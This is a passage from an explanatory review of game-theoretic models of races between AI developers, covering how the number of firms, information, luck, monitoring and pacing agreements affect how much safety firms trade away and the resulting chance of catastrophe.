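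Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth −2 to everyone, and any firm's AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −0.2 on average and losing −0.8. Every firm would prefer no race, but if others race, it would rather win than lose. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since rules that bind every firm relieve the pressure on each to race.

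#### The exceptions

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

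A firm that can convincingly commit to more safety also helps, because its rivals respond by slowing down, and all the firms may end up better off.

Finally, adding a cautious public project can lower the risk, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. In the original game, however, the project would have to be very capable to do this. Suppose a public team that always takes full precautions joined A and B. By calculation, it would need a capability above 1.4 to win, compared with A's 0.9. If its capability were between 1.3 and 1.4, A would cut safety further to stay ahead, and the risk would rise from 40 per cent to as much as 50 per cent. A public team with a capability below 1.3 would not change the risk.

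### How much computing power goes to research

Gan adds competitors without reducing each laboratory's computing power, and asks how fast the laboratories will choose to go. The model covers a takeoff period that starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power goes to making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

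Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending more months with systems that are already dangerous. When the first effect is larger, another month of delay lowers the total danger, and a laboratory will wait if that reduction outweighs what it loses by waiting.

Gan measures total danger on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three laboratories, a month of delay is worth accepting when it reduces that total by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Of this 0.083, 0.0025 reflects the ordinary loss from waiting for the reward, 0.005 arises because the laboratory ignores the danger to its two rivals, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

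In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch it to 69:

| Who sets the pace | Share going to capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
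| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding laboratories speeds up the race because each one then takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger its own speed creates and has more rivals from whom it could win the prize. When there are four or more laboratories, they put everything except the fixed safety share into research and nothing into serving customers. They can do this only because income from customers doesn't count in the game. A real company would need that income to pay for its chips.

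The table applies when the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. Gan also considers what happens when every laboratory adds its own danger. Each laboratory may then slow down when others join, but the total risk still rises in every case as the number of laboratories goes from one to five.

In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and a single laboratory would choose the same pace as the common rule. A merger would probably bring a smaller benefit, because Gan, like Armstrong and colleagues, removes a competitor without giving its resources to a partner. Two merged laboratories that pooled their computing power would make progress about 41 per cent faster at the same research share.

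#### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan took three of the model's inputs, the 18 months, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the number of laboratories (three), from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgments. Gan also assumed that the prize is half of the industry's value, that computing power doubles every six months, and that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would choose this share for research.

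The 69-month result depends on these choices and on a rule that almost stops capability research. The takeoff still finishes because computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the best takeoff would last 30 months and have a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, which depends on the assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, a common rule would lower it to 4 per cent. If a racing takeoff lasted 36 months, the rule would lengthen it to 84 months. If a head start counted for half as much in the contest, three laboratories would take 29 months without any rule, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent.

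Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one careful company can do. If only one laboratory adopted the common rule's pace, the other two would cut their research only from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to review the findings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards.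 The accord sets no penalties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) characterizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The accord sets no limit on how much computing power a company devotes to research, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Turning the same commitments into law would make them binding but would still let each company set its own pace.

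But if the accord raised every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the laboratories would put all their remaining computing power into research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

Gan's conclusion depends on treating safety and speed as separate choices. In the original game they are the same choice, so an enforceable safety standard also slows the race. If auditors could hold both A and B to a safety level of at least 0.5, B could no longer threaten to go below that, so A could raise its safety from 0.6 to 0.8 and still win. The risk would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, and a minimum of 0.7 would remove it. Real audits would have a similar effect if a company had to delay a system that failed one. The accord doesn't clearly require such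 a delay, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

### Sharing technology and revealing capability

Gan found that immediate publication would slow laboratories to the common rule's pace. This seems to contradict the original model, in which two teams that know they are equal give up safety altogether and disaster is certain.

The difference is whether a team can still get ahead. In the earlier example, A and B have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity of 0.5. If A reveals its capability but keeps its methods secret, the gap stays at 0.3 and A's safety at 0.6. If A gives B enough know-how to close half the gap, A's safety falls to 0.3. If A closes the gap completely, both teams' safety falls to zero, because either could still win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other.

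In Gan's model, the laboratories also share any later gains from hurrying, so none of them can win by being reckless. The number of laboratories then no longer affects the danger either.

In the original game, sharing would not change the risk unless it was complete. Suppose each team immediately received half of any advantage its rival had, whether from talent or from skipping precautions. Every difference in score would be half as large, but the team with the higher score would still be certain to win. Both teams would face the same choices as before, and the risk would stay at 40 per cent. The same would be true if they shared nine-tenths of any advantage.

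Partial openness does better in Gan's model because a small lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning but does not guarantee a win. A one-year head start makes a laboratory about 2.5 times as likely to win the prize as a given rival, while a one-month head start makes it only about 8 per cent more likely. Publishing after a month's delay would therefore restore only a small part of the competition, if the laboratories kept no other research private.

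## What changes when luck helps decide the winner

In the original 2013 game, the team with the higher score always wins. In a peer-reviewed article published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2023, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck help decide the winner. They kept the original payoffs, the evenly spread capabilities and the three information cases, but limited the race to two states. The original game is a special case of theirs, so their article is the closest test of its results.

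### Turning scores into odds

A logistic formula, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, converts the lead in score into a chance of winning:

**chance that A wins = 1/[1 + exp(−m × A's lead in score)]**

Here exp is the exponential function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of races at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m goes to infinity, the team with the higher score always wins, as in the original game.

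Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, which helps in judging whether a given m is high. If two equally capable teams compete and one takes every precaution while the other takes none, the careless team wins 73 per cent of the time at m = 1, 98 per cent at m = 4 and 99.8 per cent at m = 6. So at m = 6, luck matters only when teams have fairly similar scores.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the article, discusses what would make an AI race decisive. If developers know they can build advanced AI with larger training runs of existing algorithms, the team with more computing power has a reliable advantage, and m is high. If they still have to search through many possible approaches, a weaker team may find the right one first, and m is low. Nobody has estimated m for a real race.

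### Public information

A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε loses ε times its chance of winning, as before. If that chance is p, the cut raises it by ε × m × p × (1 − p). Each extra win is worth the team's own safety minus (1 − e) times its rival's. The team stops cutting when the two sides balance:

m(1 − p) × [own safety − (1 − e) × rival's safety] = 1

For two equally capable teams, p is a half and both safety levels are the same, so

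**safety of equal teams = 2/(me)**

or 1 if the result is higher. Without luck, equal teams give up safety altogether. With e = 0.5 and m = 10, they keep safety of 0.4.

Teams A and B from the earlier example have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity of 0.5. Solving both teams' conditions together gives these calculated results:

| Decisiveness, m | A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
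|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 65% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 76% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 86% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 98% | 46% |
| Infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100% | 40% |

A lot of luck makes this race much safer, because neither team gains much by skimping on safety. But a little luck makes it more dangerous than no luck at all. In the original game, which has no luck, A only needs to match B's score. At m = 20, a bigger lead improves A's odds of winning, so A gives up some safety to extend its lead. B also wins about one race in seven, and its AI is more dangerous than A's.

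Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the public-information game has exactly one equilibrium for every m above 0. The only result they prove about risk is that it is higher at infinite m than when m is close to 0. In their simulations of the values in between, risk rises sharply at first and then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

### No information

When neither team knows any capability, both choose

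**s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)])**

or 1 if the result is higher. F describes a team's capability after adding luck, so F(μ) − F(0) is the chance that this luck-adjusted capability still falls between 0 and μ. More luck pushes it outside that range more often. The bracket shrinks and safety rises. Without luck the bracket equals 1, and the formula becomes the original one for two teams.

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot their main results for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. With these values, by calculation, both teams take full precautions until m reaches about 4.8. The risk is 11 per cent at m = 10 and 16 per cent at m = 20, and it approaches 20 per cent as luck disappears. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that in this information case the risk rises with m whenever it is above zero.

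### Private information and the reversal

With private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues again derive a rule in which stronger teams choose more safety, and prove that the risk from this rule rises with m. They also prove that private information is never safer than no information. To compare no information with public information, they give graphs for a few values of e and μ instead of a proof. In the published article, they say only that no information is safest for much of the range.

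Their best-known conclusion is that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. In the plotted case, public information is safer below m = 6 and more dangerous above it. This would limit the information hazard in the original paper to races where luck matters little.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the reversal by how quickly teams respond to luck. When capabilities are public, the two scores end up close together, so the odds are very sensitive to m. As m falls, both teams soon gain less from cutting corners, and they raise their safety quickly. When capabilities are private, the gap in scores is typically wider and a change in m hardly affects the odds, so the teams respond slowly.

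The evidence for the reversal is numerical. The 2022 draft gives two points, at m = 4 and m = 7, and both depend on the formula for private information, which does not quite fit the game.

In the game, teams choose their safety levels before luck affects their scores. The draft's proof instead adds luck to a rival's capability first, then applies the safety rule to the total. A lucky rival therefore gives up part of that advantage for extra safety, which a real rival could not do because it would not yet know its luck. As a result, luck counts for less than m implies, and private information looks more dangerous than it is. The published article uses the same formula.

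The problem is visible when μ is 0. All teams then have the same capability, so information about capability makes no difference and the three formulas should give the same safety. At e = 1, the formulas for no information and public information both give 2/m, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m. With m = 4, that is 0.35 instead of 0.5.

The table compares the draft's figures for the plotted case with an approximate numerical solution of the game as stated. The no-information figures and the last row were also calculated.

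| Decisiveness, m | No information | Private, published formula | Private, game as stated | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the game solved as stated, private information is safer than public at both of the draft's points, and the reversal disappears.

Luck can also make public information riskier than private information. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the original formulas give a risk of 56 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information. At m = 10, the risks are about 31 and 36 per cent. Luck removes the limit that private information otherwise puts on a weak team's safety, because a careful team with a low score can still win. With public information, closely matched teams still have a strong reason to cut corners.

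These few cases do not show that luck always favours secrecy. Public information must still be safer in some races with a little luck, since the original formulas already make it safer when both enmity and the spread of capability are low enough. But the claim that openness becomes safer as races become less decisive has lost its main support. The choice between secrecy and openness also matters less when luck is very important. If m is at most 1/e, full safety is an equilibrium whatever the teams know, so there is no risk to reduce.

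### The printed condition for a race without luck

The crossover that Emery-Xu and colleagues give for a race without luck has a cube where the original formulas lead to a square. The cube also appears in the June 2022 draft and in an August 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so it is not a printing error by the journal. The draft attributes the crossover condition to Armstrong and colleagues, but their paper contains only the risk formulas from which it can be derived, so the mistake probably arose in that derivation.

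In the plotted case, where e = 0.9, the printed condition would make public information safer until μ reaches 2.84. The original formulas put the crossover at about 1.44, the value of μ in the plot. At that value, the calculated risk without luck is 49.47 per cent with private information and 49.48 per cent with public information. The version with a square does not apply here either, because μ is below 1 + e.

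A label on the plot in the August 2023 manuscript marks the two cases as equal at the infinite limit, so the researchers probably chose these values on purpose. Starting from a tie makes it clear which case luck favours, but it also means that even a small error in one formula can reverse the answer.

### When the loser's safety also counts

In their second extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues make the chance of avoiding disaster a weighted average of both teams' safety, instead of the winner's alone:

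**overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety**

At γ = 1 only the winner matters, and at γ = 0.5 both teams matter equally. The 2022 draft suggests that γ would be close to 1 if one developer suddenly found an algorithm that produced transformative AI, and lower if progress were gradual, because the losers would then have powerful systems too. The published article gives the example of the space race, in which the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later. If every test carries some risk, the losing side's tests count as well.

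Shared responsibility makes the teams less careful. A team's precautions now do less to protect its own victory, and part of their benefit goes to the rival if the rival wins. Economists call this a public-good problem, in which people provide too little of something when others receive much of the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it to air pollution, where countries have cut sulphur emissions much further than nitrogen oxide emissions because more of the benefit from cutting sulphur stays within the country that makes the cuts.

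With no information, they prove that the safety formula is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

In the original game, which has no luck, two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 choose safety of 0.5. If both teams' safety counts equally, that level is reduced by a multiplier of 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The multiplier approaches 1 as enmity approaches 0, because a team that does not mind losing is willing to protect its rival's success.

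When teams know their capabilities, risk is also higher because the loser is usually the weaker team, and weaker teams usually take fewer precautions. Giving more weight to the loser therefore lowers overall safety even if nobody's choices change. With private information and low enough enmity, however, some weak teams choose full safety, because they expect to lose and can contribute most by making the winner's success more likely. Moderately strong teams then become the most dangerous. The formulas for this case use the same treatment of luck as before, so their exact values are doubtful. For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on simulations, in which risk falls steadily as γ rises from 0.5 to 1.

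The weighted average suits a single danger to which both teams contribute, but it fits less well if each team could cause a separate disaster. With γ = 0.5 and safety levels of 0.9 and 0.5, the formula gives a 70 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If both teams ran their systems and the two risks were independent, the chance would be 45 per cent.

### Teams that fear disaster differently

A third extension lets states disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more about avoiding disaster than autocracies do, citing research on how much each tries to avoid casualties in war. They find that expected safety rises or stays the same as states, on average, care more about avoiding disaster. A democracy also chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

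In the race between A and B, one team's attitude to disaster affects the other team's safety level. A team that minds disaster less has higher enmity in the model, because losing to a rival seems worse by comparison. Suppose B's enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while A's stays the same. Without luck, A has to choose a safety level that B will not want to undercut, which is the gap divided by B's enmity. A's safety level therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.4, although A is as worried about disaster as before.

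The result does not depend on the type of government, so it would also apply to a cautious company racing against one whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated. The evidence about democracies is indirect, because a government that tries to limit its own casualties in war may still accept a small chance of a very large accident.

### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap with the leader was large:

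| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race |
| Public capabilities | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The pattern in these cases matches the model, but they illustrate the model rather than test it, because none includes a measure of how much safety a state gave up. The missile race is treated as an example of high risk because the United States built so many missiles. But most of that build-up added to an existing weapon, and Emery-Xu and colleagues begin by distinguishing such races from races for a new technology. The United States was not really behind, either, since it had ten times as many missiles as the Soviet Union in 1961.

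The explanation of this case also changed between the August 2023 manuscript and the published article. In the manuscript, Soviet leaders developed their missiles slowly because they knew they were ahead. In the article, they exaggerated their strength in the hope that the Americans would give up, and the plan backfired. Both versions use the case to support the same conclusion, which suggests that the facts do little to constrain the explanation.

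Sputnik is a better example of a public demonstration that spurred a close rival. But its launch won the Soviet Union the race to put up the first satellite, which would have ended the original game. The American reaction makes sense only as part of a longer race with further prizes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that the space race was probably less dangerous overall than many other technology races.

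South Africa's secrecy may well have prevented a reaction, but no close competitor is identified that would have raced if it had known. The two superpowers mentioned were far ahead. South Africa also had a simpler reason for secrecy, which was that discovery could have led to isolation or retaliation.

The treaty case has a similar weakness. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons and did not race, which the researchers attribute partly to a large and well-known gap. But members of the treaty also gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and a weapons programme risked a strong international response. North Korea did pursue weapons, which the researchers attribute to its high enmity. Without a separate measure of enmity, they could explain almost any exception this way.

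#### Decisiveness and the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately when it could have a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test despite Teller's fears that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

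This fits the prediction that teams give up more safety as m rises. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which made losing worse, so higher enmity could explain the same change. Confidence that a bomb would work is also not quite the same as decisiveness, because a government could be sure that somebody would succeed without knowing whether a small lead would determine who succeeded first.

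Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to warn that exaggerated confidence about the path to a technology can make a race more dangerous, because teams choose their safety according to the m they believe in. This warning does not depend on the disputed comparison between public and private information. Their example of such exaggeration, talk in 2023 that language models might soon lead to human-level AI, now looks like a poor one. They also suggest that a team might cut corners on safety because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if the team does not believe this itself.

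#### What an experiment can add

An experiment can hold enmity and the rules constant, which isn't possible with historical cases. In the AI-race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the opponent's previous move was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, in every version of the analysis that included this predictor. The data covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

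That finding supports the idea of a race to the bottom, although it comes from an exploratory analysis. It provides little evidence about decisiveness, because the researchers did not vary how strongly a lead affected the chance of winning. They also gave every pair the same kind of information about the race. Varying those two features separately would test the model much more directly than another historical case would.

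## What changes when teams can watch each other and stop

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players saw their opponent's last move before making their own. In the original game, all teams choose once, at the same time, so a team that holds back cannot show its rivals that it has done so, and they cannot hold back in return.

Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let competitors respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, from July, two firms advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, the firms can speed up or slow down whenever they like. In both games, the danger depends on how far the leading firm has got, not on a separate safety level for each firm, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

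### Why the race has a limit

In the stopping game, both firms start with the same technology and advance at the same fixed speed. Each earns profits throughout, which rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster can occur at a rate called the hazard, which never falls as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, a disaster can no longer occur, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

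If a firm is level with its rival and believes the rival is about to stop, advancing a little further would raise all its future profits by some percentage but might also destroy them. The firm should continue only while that percentage gain exceeds the probability that the advance destroys its profits. The limit is the first point at which this is no longer true.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium carries the technology past this limit. The argument has three steps:

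1. Suppose one firm has stopped and the other reaches the limit alone. Going further would put more at risk than it would add, so the remaining firm stops.
2. Suppose both firms reach the limit together. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, for the reason in step 1. Stopping therefore ends the danger immediately.
3. The best a firm could hope for by continuing is that its rival stands still. Continuing doesn't pay even then, and it pays less if the rival also advances. So both firms stop.

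The same reasoning works with more than two firms, because each one that stops knows the others will follow.

This limit can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time, and a firm that pulls ahead also takes customers from its rival. When the firms are level, those customers are worth another 0.5, so each firm keeps going until the hazard reaches 0.8. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, it reaches that level at time 3.5, by which point the calculated chance of disaster is 78 per cent.

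If the two firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would ignore the competition for customers, since any customers one firm gains, the other loses. They would stop at time 1.0, when the chance of disaster is 22 per cent. If market share depends more heavily on who is ahead, the limit moves further out, much as higher enmity lowers safety in the original game.

In every equilibrium, the technology also advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had made no progress, which in this example is time 1.9. The firms may stop at different times before the limit, or together exactly at it.

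### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival is creating.

In their main example, the hazard is 1, so a race that never stops lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. The danger is already high enough that both firms would stop at once if they could see each other perfectly. These are the calculated values of three outcomes to a firm, as multiples of its current profit per unit of time:

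- Both firms stop now: 10
- Both race until disaster: 1.18
- The firm stops but its rival never notices: 0.74

A firm that stops first is betting that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. If the rival takes more than 15 units of time to notice, on average, the bet isn't worth making, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, although there are also equilibria in which they stop. If the average delay is shorter, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

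A delay of 15 units is very long, since the rival would then notice in time in only one race in 16. The bet is still worthwhile at those odds because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Two firms may therefore need very little detection if the danger is severe and each is certain that the other is rational.

With faster detection, each firm is instead tempted to let the other stop first, because the firm that stops second ends up slightly ahead. Both may therefore keep going past the limit. But the second firm gains only the progress it makes before noticing the stop, while every moment of waiting endangers both. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under conditions their example meets, the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the detection delay does.

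### When a firm doubts that its rival is rational

All of this assumes each firm is sure its rival would stop when stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose the rival might be a "crazy type", which never stops, whatever the danger. A company whose leaders thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational.

Rational firms can still stop in two ways. They can stop together at an agreed moment, without waiting for proof that the other has done so. Or one can stop first and rely on its rival to follow when it notices. With an average delay of two units, the main example gives these calculated zones:

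| Trust that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, and the chance that they race forever has an upper bound |

In the low-trust zone, a firm that stops is too likely to be left behind by a rival that never stops. In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing until it saw the firm stop. This limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. At 50 per cent trust, that chance is at most 4.4 per cent.

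The thresholds of 9 and 17 per cent are low because the example assumes a high hazard of 1. If the hazard were 0.6, every equilibrium would be a race until trust reached about 38 per cent.

### How faster detection can prevent stopping

One might expect faster detection to help at every level of trust. Fudenberg and Koh show that it can first destroy an agreement to stop early and only later make stopping possible again. In their example, the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, which means trust of about 8 per cent. The table gives the calculated value of each plan to a firm:

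| Average delay | Stop together as agreed | Keep going until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first | Race until disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When detection is slow, a firm does better to stop as agreed than to wait for proof that the other has stopped, because disaster may come first. When the average delay falls to one unit of time, waiting becomes the better plan. Each rational firm would then wait for the other, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first isn't worthwhile, and the only equilibrium is a race until disaster.

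With a delay of a quarter of a unit, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is better than racing. The changes occur at average delays of about 2.3 and 0.56 units.

The firms can now stop one after the other, but they don't regain the ability to stop at the same moment, because each would still break an agreement to do so. The guarantee of stopping is also weak at this level of trust. Two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 56 per cent at a detection delay of 0.25, and up to 30 per cent even if detection were instant, so better monitoring can't fully replace trust.

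These results depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that leaves a permanent background danger once it exists. A firm then stops only if going further would make the danger grow fast enough. A severe but constant danger wouldn't make any firm stop, and firms already facing a high risk would have less future profit to protect.

### Slowing down while safety catches up

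In the September game, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed, g, below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, both firms face a hazard that continues, even if they pause, until the threshold catches up.

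The firms can therefore avoid all danger without halting if they advance at the same speed as the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. Whether it can last depends mainly on the hazard the firms would face if they went faster.

Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. The leader is exactly at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and can either race or slow to the threshold's speed until the rival catches up. The table uses the profit figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. Values are again multiples of the leader's current profit:

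| Hazard above the threshold | Leader races now | Leader slows, then both pace | Leader slows, then both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, the leader prefers to race even if its rival would pace with it. At 0.9, slowing is worthwhile only if the rival paces too, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 1.2, the leader gains from slowing for a while even if both firms will race afterwards, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

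Two cutoffs separate these cases. "Own gain" is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its profits, and "rival's harm" is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. In the example, own gain is 2 and rival's harm is 1.

- Pacing can last if the hazard is at least (1 − g) × (own gain − rival's harm), or 0.5 in the example.
- Racing can last if the hazard is no more than (1 − g) × own gain, or 1 in the example.

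When both firms race, each gains from its own extra speed but loses from its rival's. If the net gain is larger than the hazard, both do better by racing than by pacing, and no promise of restraint will hold. Against a rival that is going to race anyway, a firm suffers the rival's harm whatever it does. Slowing down then costs it the whole of its own gain, so only a higher hazard can make it slow down without the other's cooperation. (Where the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

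A more dangerous technology can lead to a safer outcome. Two firms that start level at the threshold with a hazard of 0.3 will race, and have a 26 per cent chance of disaster in the first unit of time. At a hazard of 1.2, they can pace with no danger. But firms respond to the hazard they believe they face. If they thought it was 0.3 when it was really 1.2, they would race, and the chance of disaster in the first unit of time would be 70 per cent.

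Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier, because a firm gives up less by slowing to the threshold's speed. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing would then become possible but not certain, because racing would also remain an equilibrium.

In this middle range, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Both keep to the threshold as long as neither has ever left it, and both race forever if either does. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

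Pacing is harder to begin once the firms are far above the threshold, because they would have to give up growth while still in danger. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, whereas a race at that hazard takes 1.1 units on average to end in disaster. If safety were further behind, both would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

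### When companies hide their internal models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes another version of the game, in which a firm deploys each advance after a fixed delay and its rival learns of the advance only when it is deployed.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race until its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but the cheating firm keeps the lead it has built. The longer the rival takes to notice, the bigger that lead can be, so the threat of a future race deters cheating less.

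With the same profit figures and a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last only if the lag is no more than about 0.61 units of time, roughly half the average time a race would take to end in disaster. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest workable lag is 0.09 units. Pacing cannot last with any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can last with any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. These figures are calculated from the published condition.

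The game assumes that a hidden model is harmless and unprofitable until its release, which is a serious simplification. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which would make secret racing more tempting than it is in the game. But the company could also lose control of the model before anyone outside has heard of it, and that risk would make secret racing less tempting.

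### Knowing a rival's strength and seeing what it does

Fudenberg and Koh's results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning that more information can make a race more dangerous, because the warning is about knowing a rival's capability and the new games are about observing its conduct. In the stopping game, the firms already know they are equally capable, so they have only each other's decisions to watch for. The deployment-lag game also starts with equal capabilities that both firms know, so the lag hides only whether a rival has since sped up.

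Teams A and B from the earlier examples have known capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity of 0.5. When they choose once, the risk is 40 per cent. If they instead agree on full safety, and either team can respond if it sees the other cheat, A wins and gets 1, and B gets 0.5.

B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, for a payoff of almost 0.7. But if A noticed in time and both teams returned to their original choices, B would get only 0.3. B therefore keeps the agreement if A has at least an even chance of noticing in time. By this calculation, the risk falls from 40 per cent to zero, although neither team has learned anything new about the other's capability.

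Seeing a rival's conduct doesn't guarantee restraint. In the first section's example, A and B took turns cutting safety. Each could see what the other had done, but safety kept falling because each team considered only its next move. Visibility helps when a team expects its rival to respond and the response would come soon enough to matter.

The two lines of research are therefore compatible, but neither shows what would happen if teams were unsure of each other's strength and could also watch each other's behaviour. This case matters in practice because the same evidence often reveals both strength and behaviour. If a company published its capability every month, rivals could see whether it was slowing down and how close they were to catching it.

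### The calls to pace AI development

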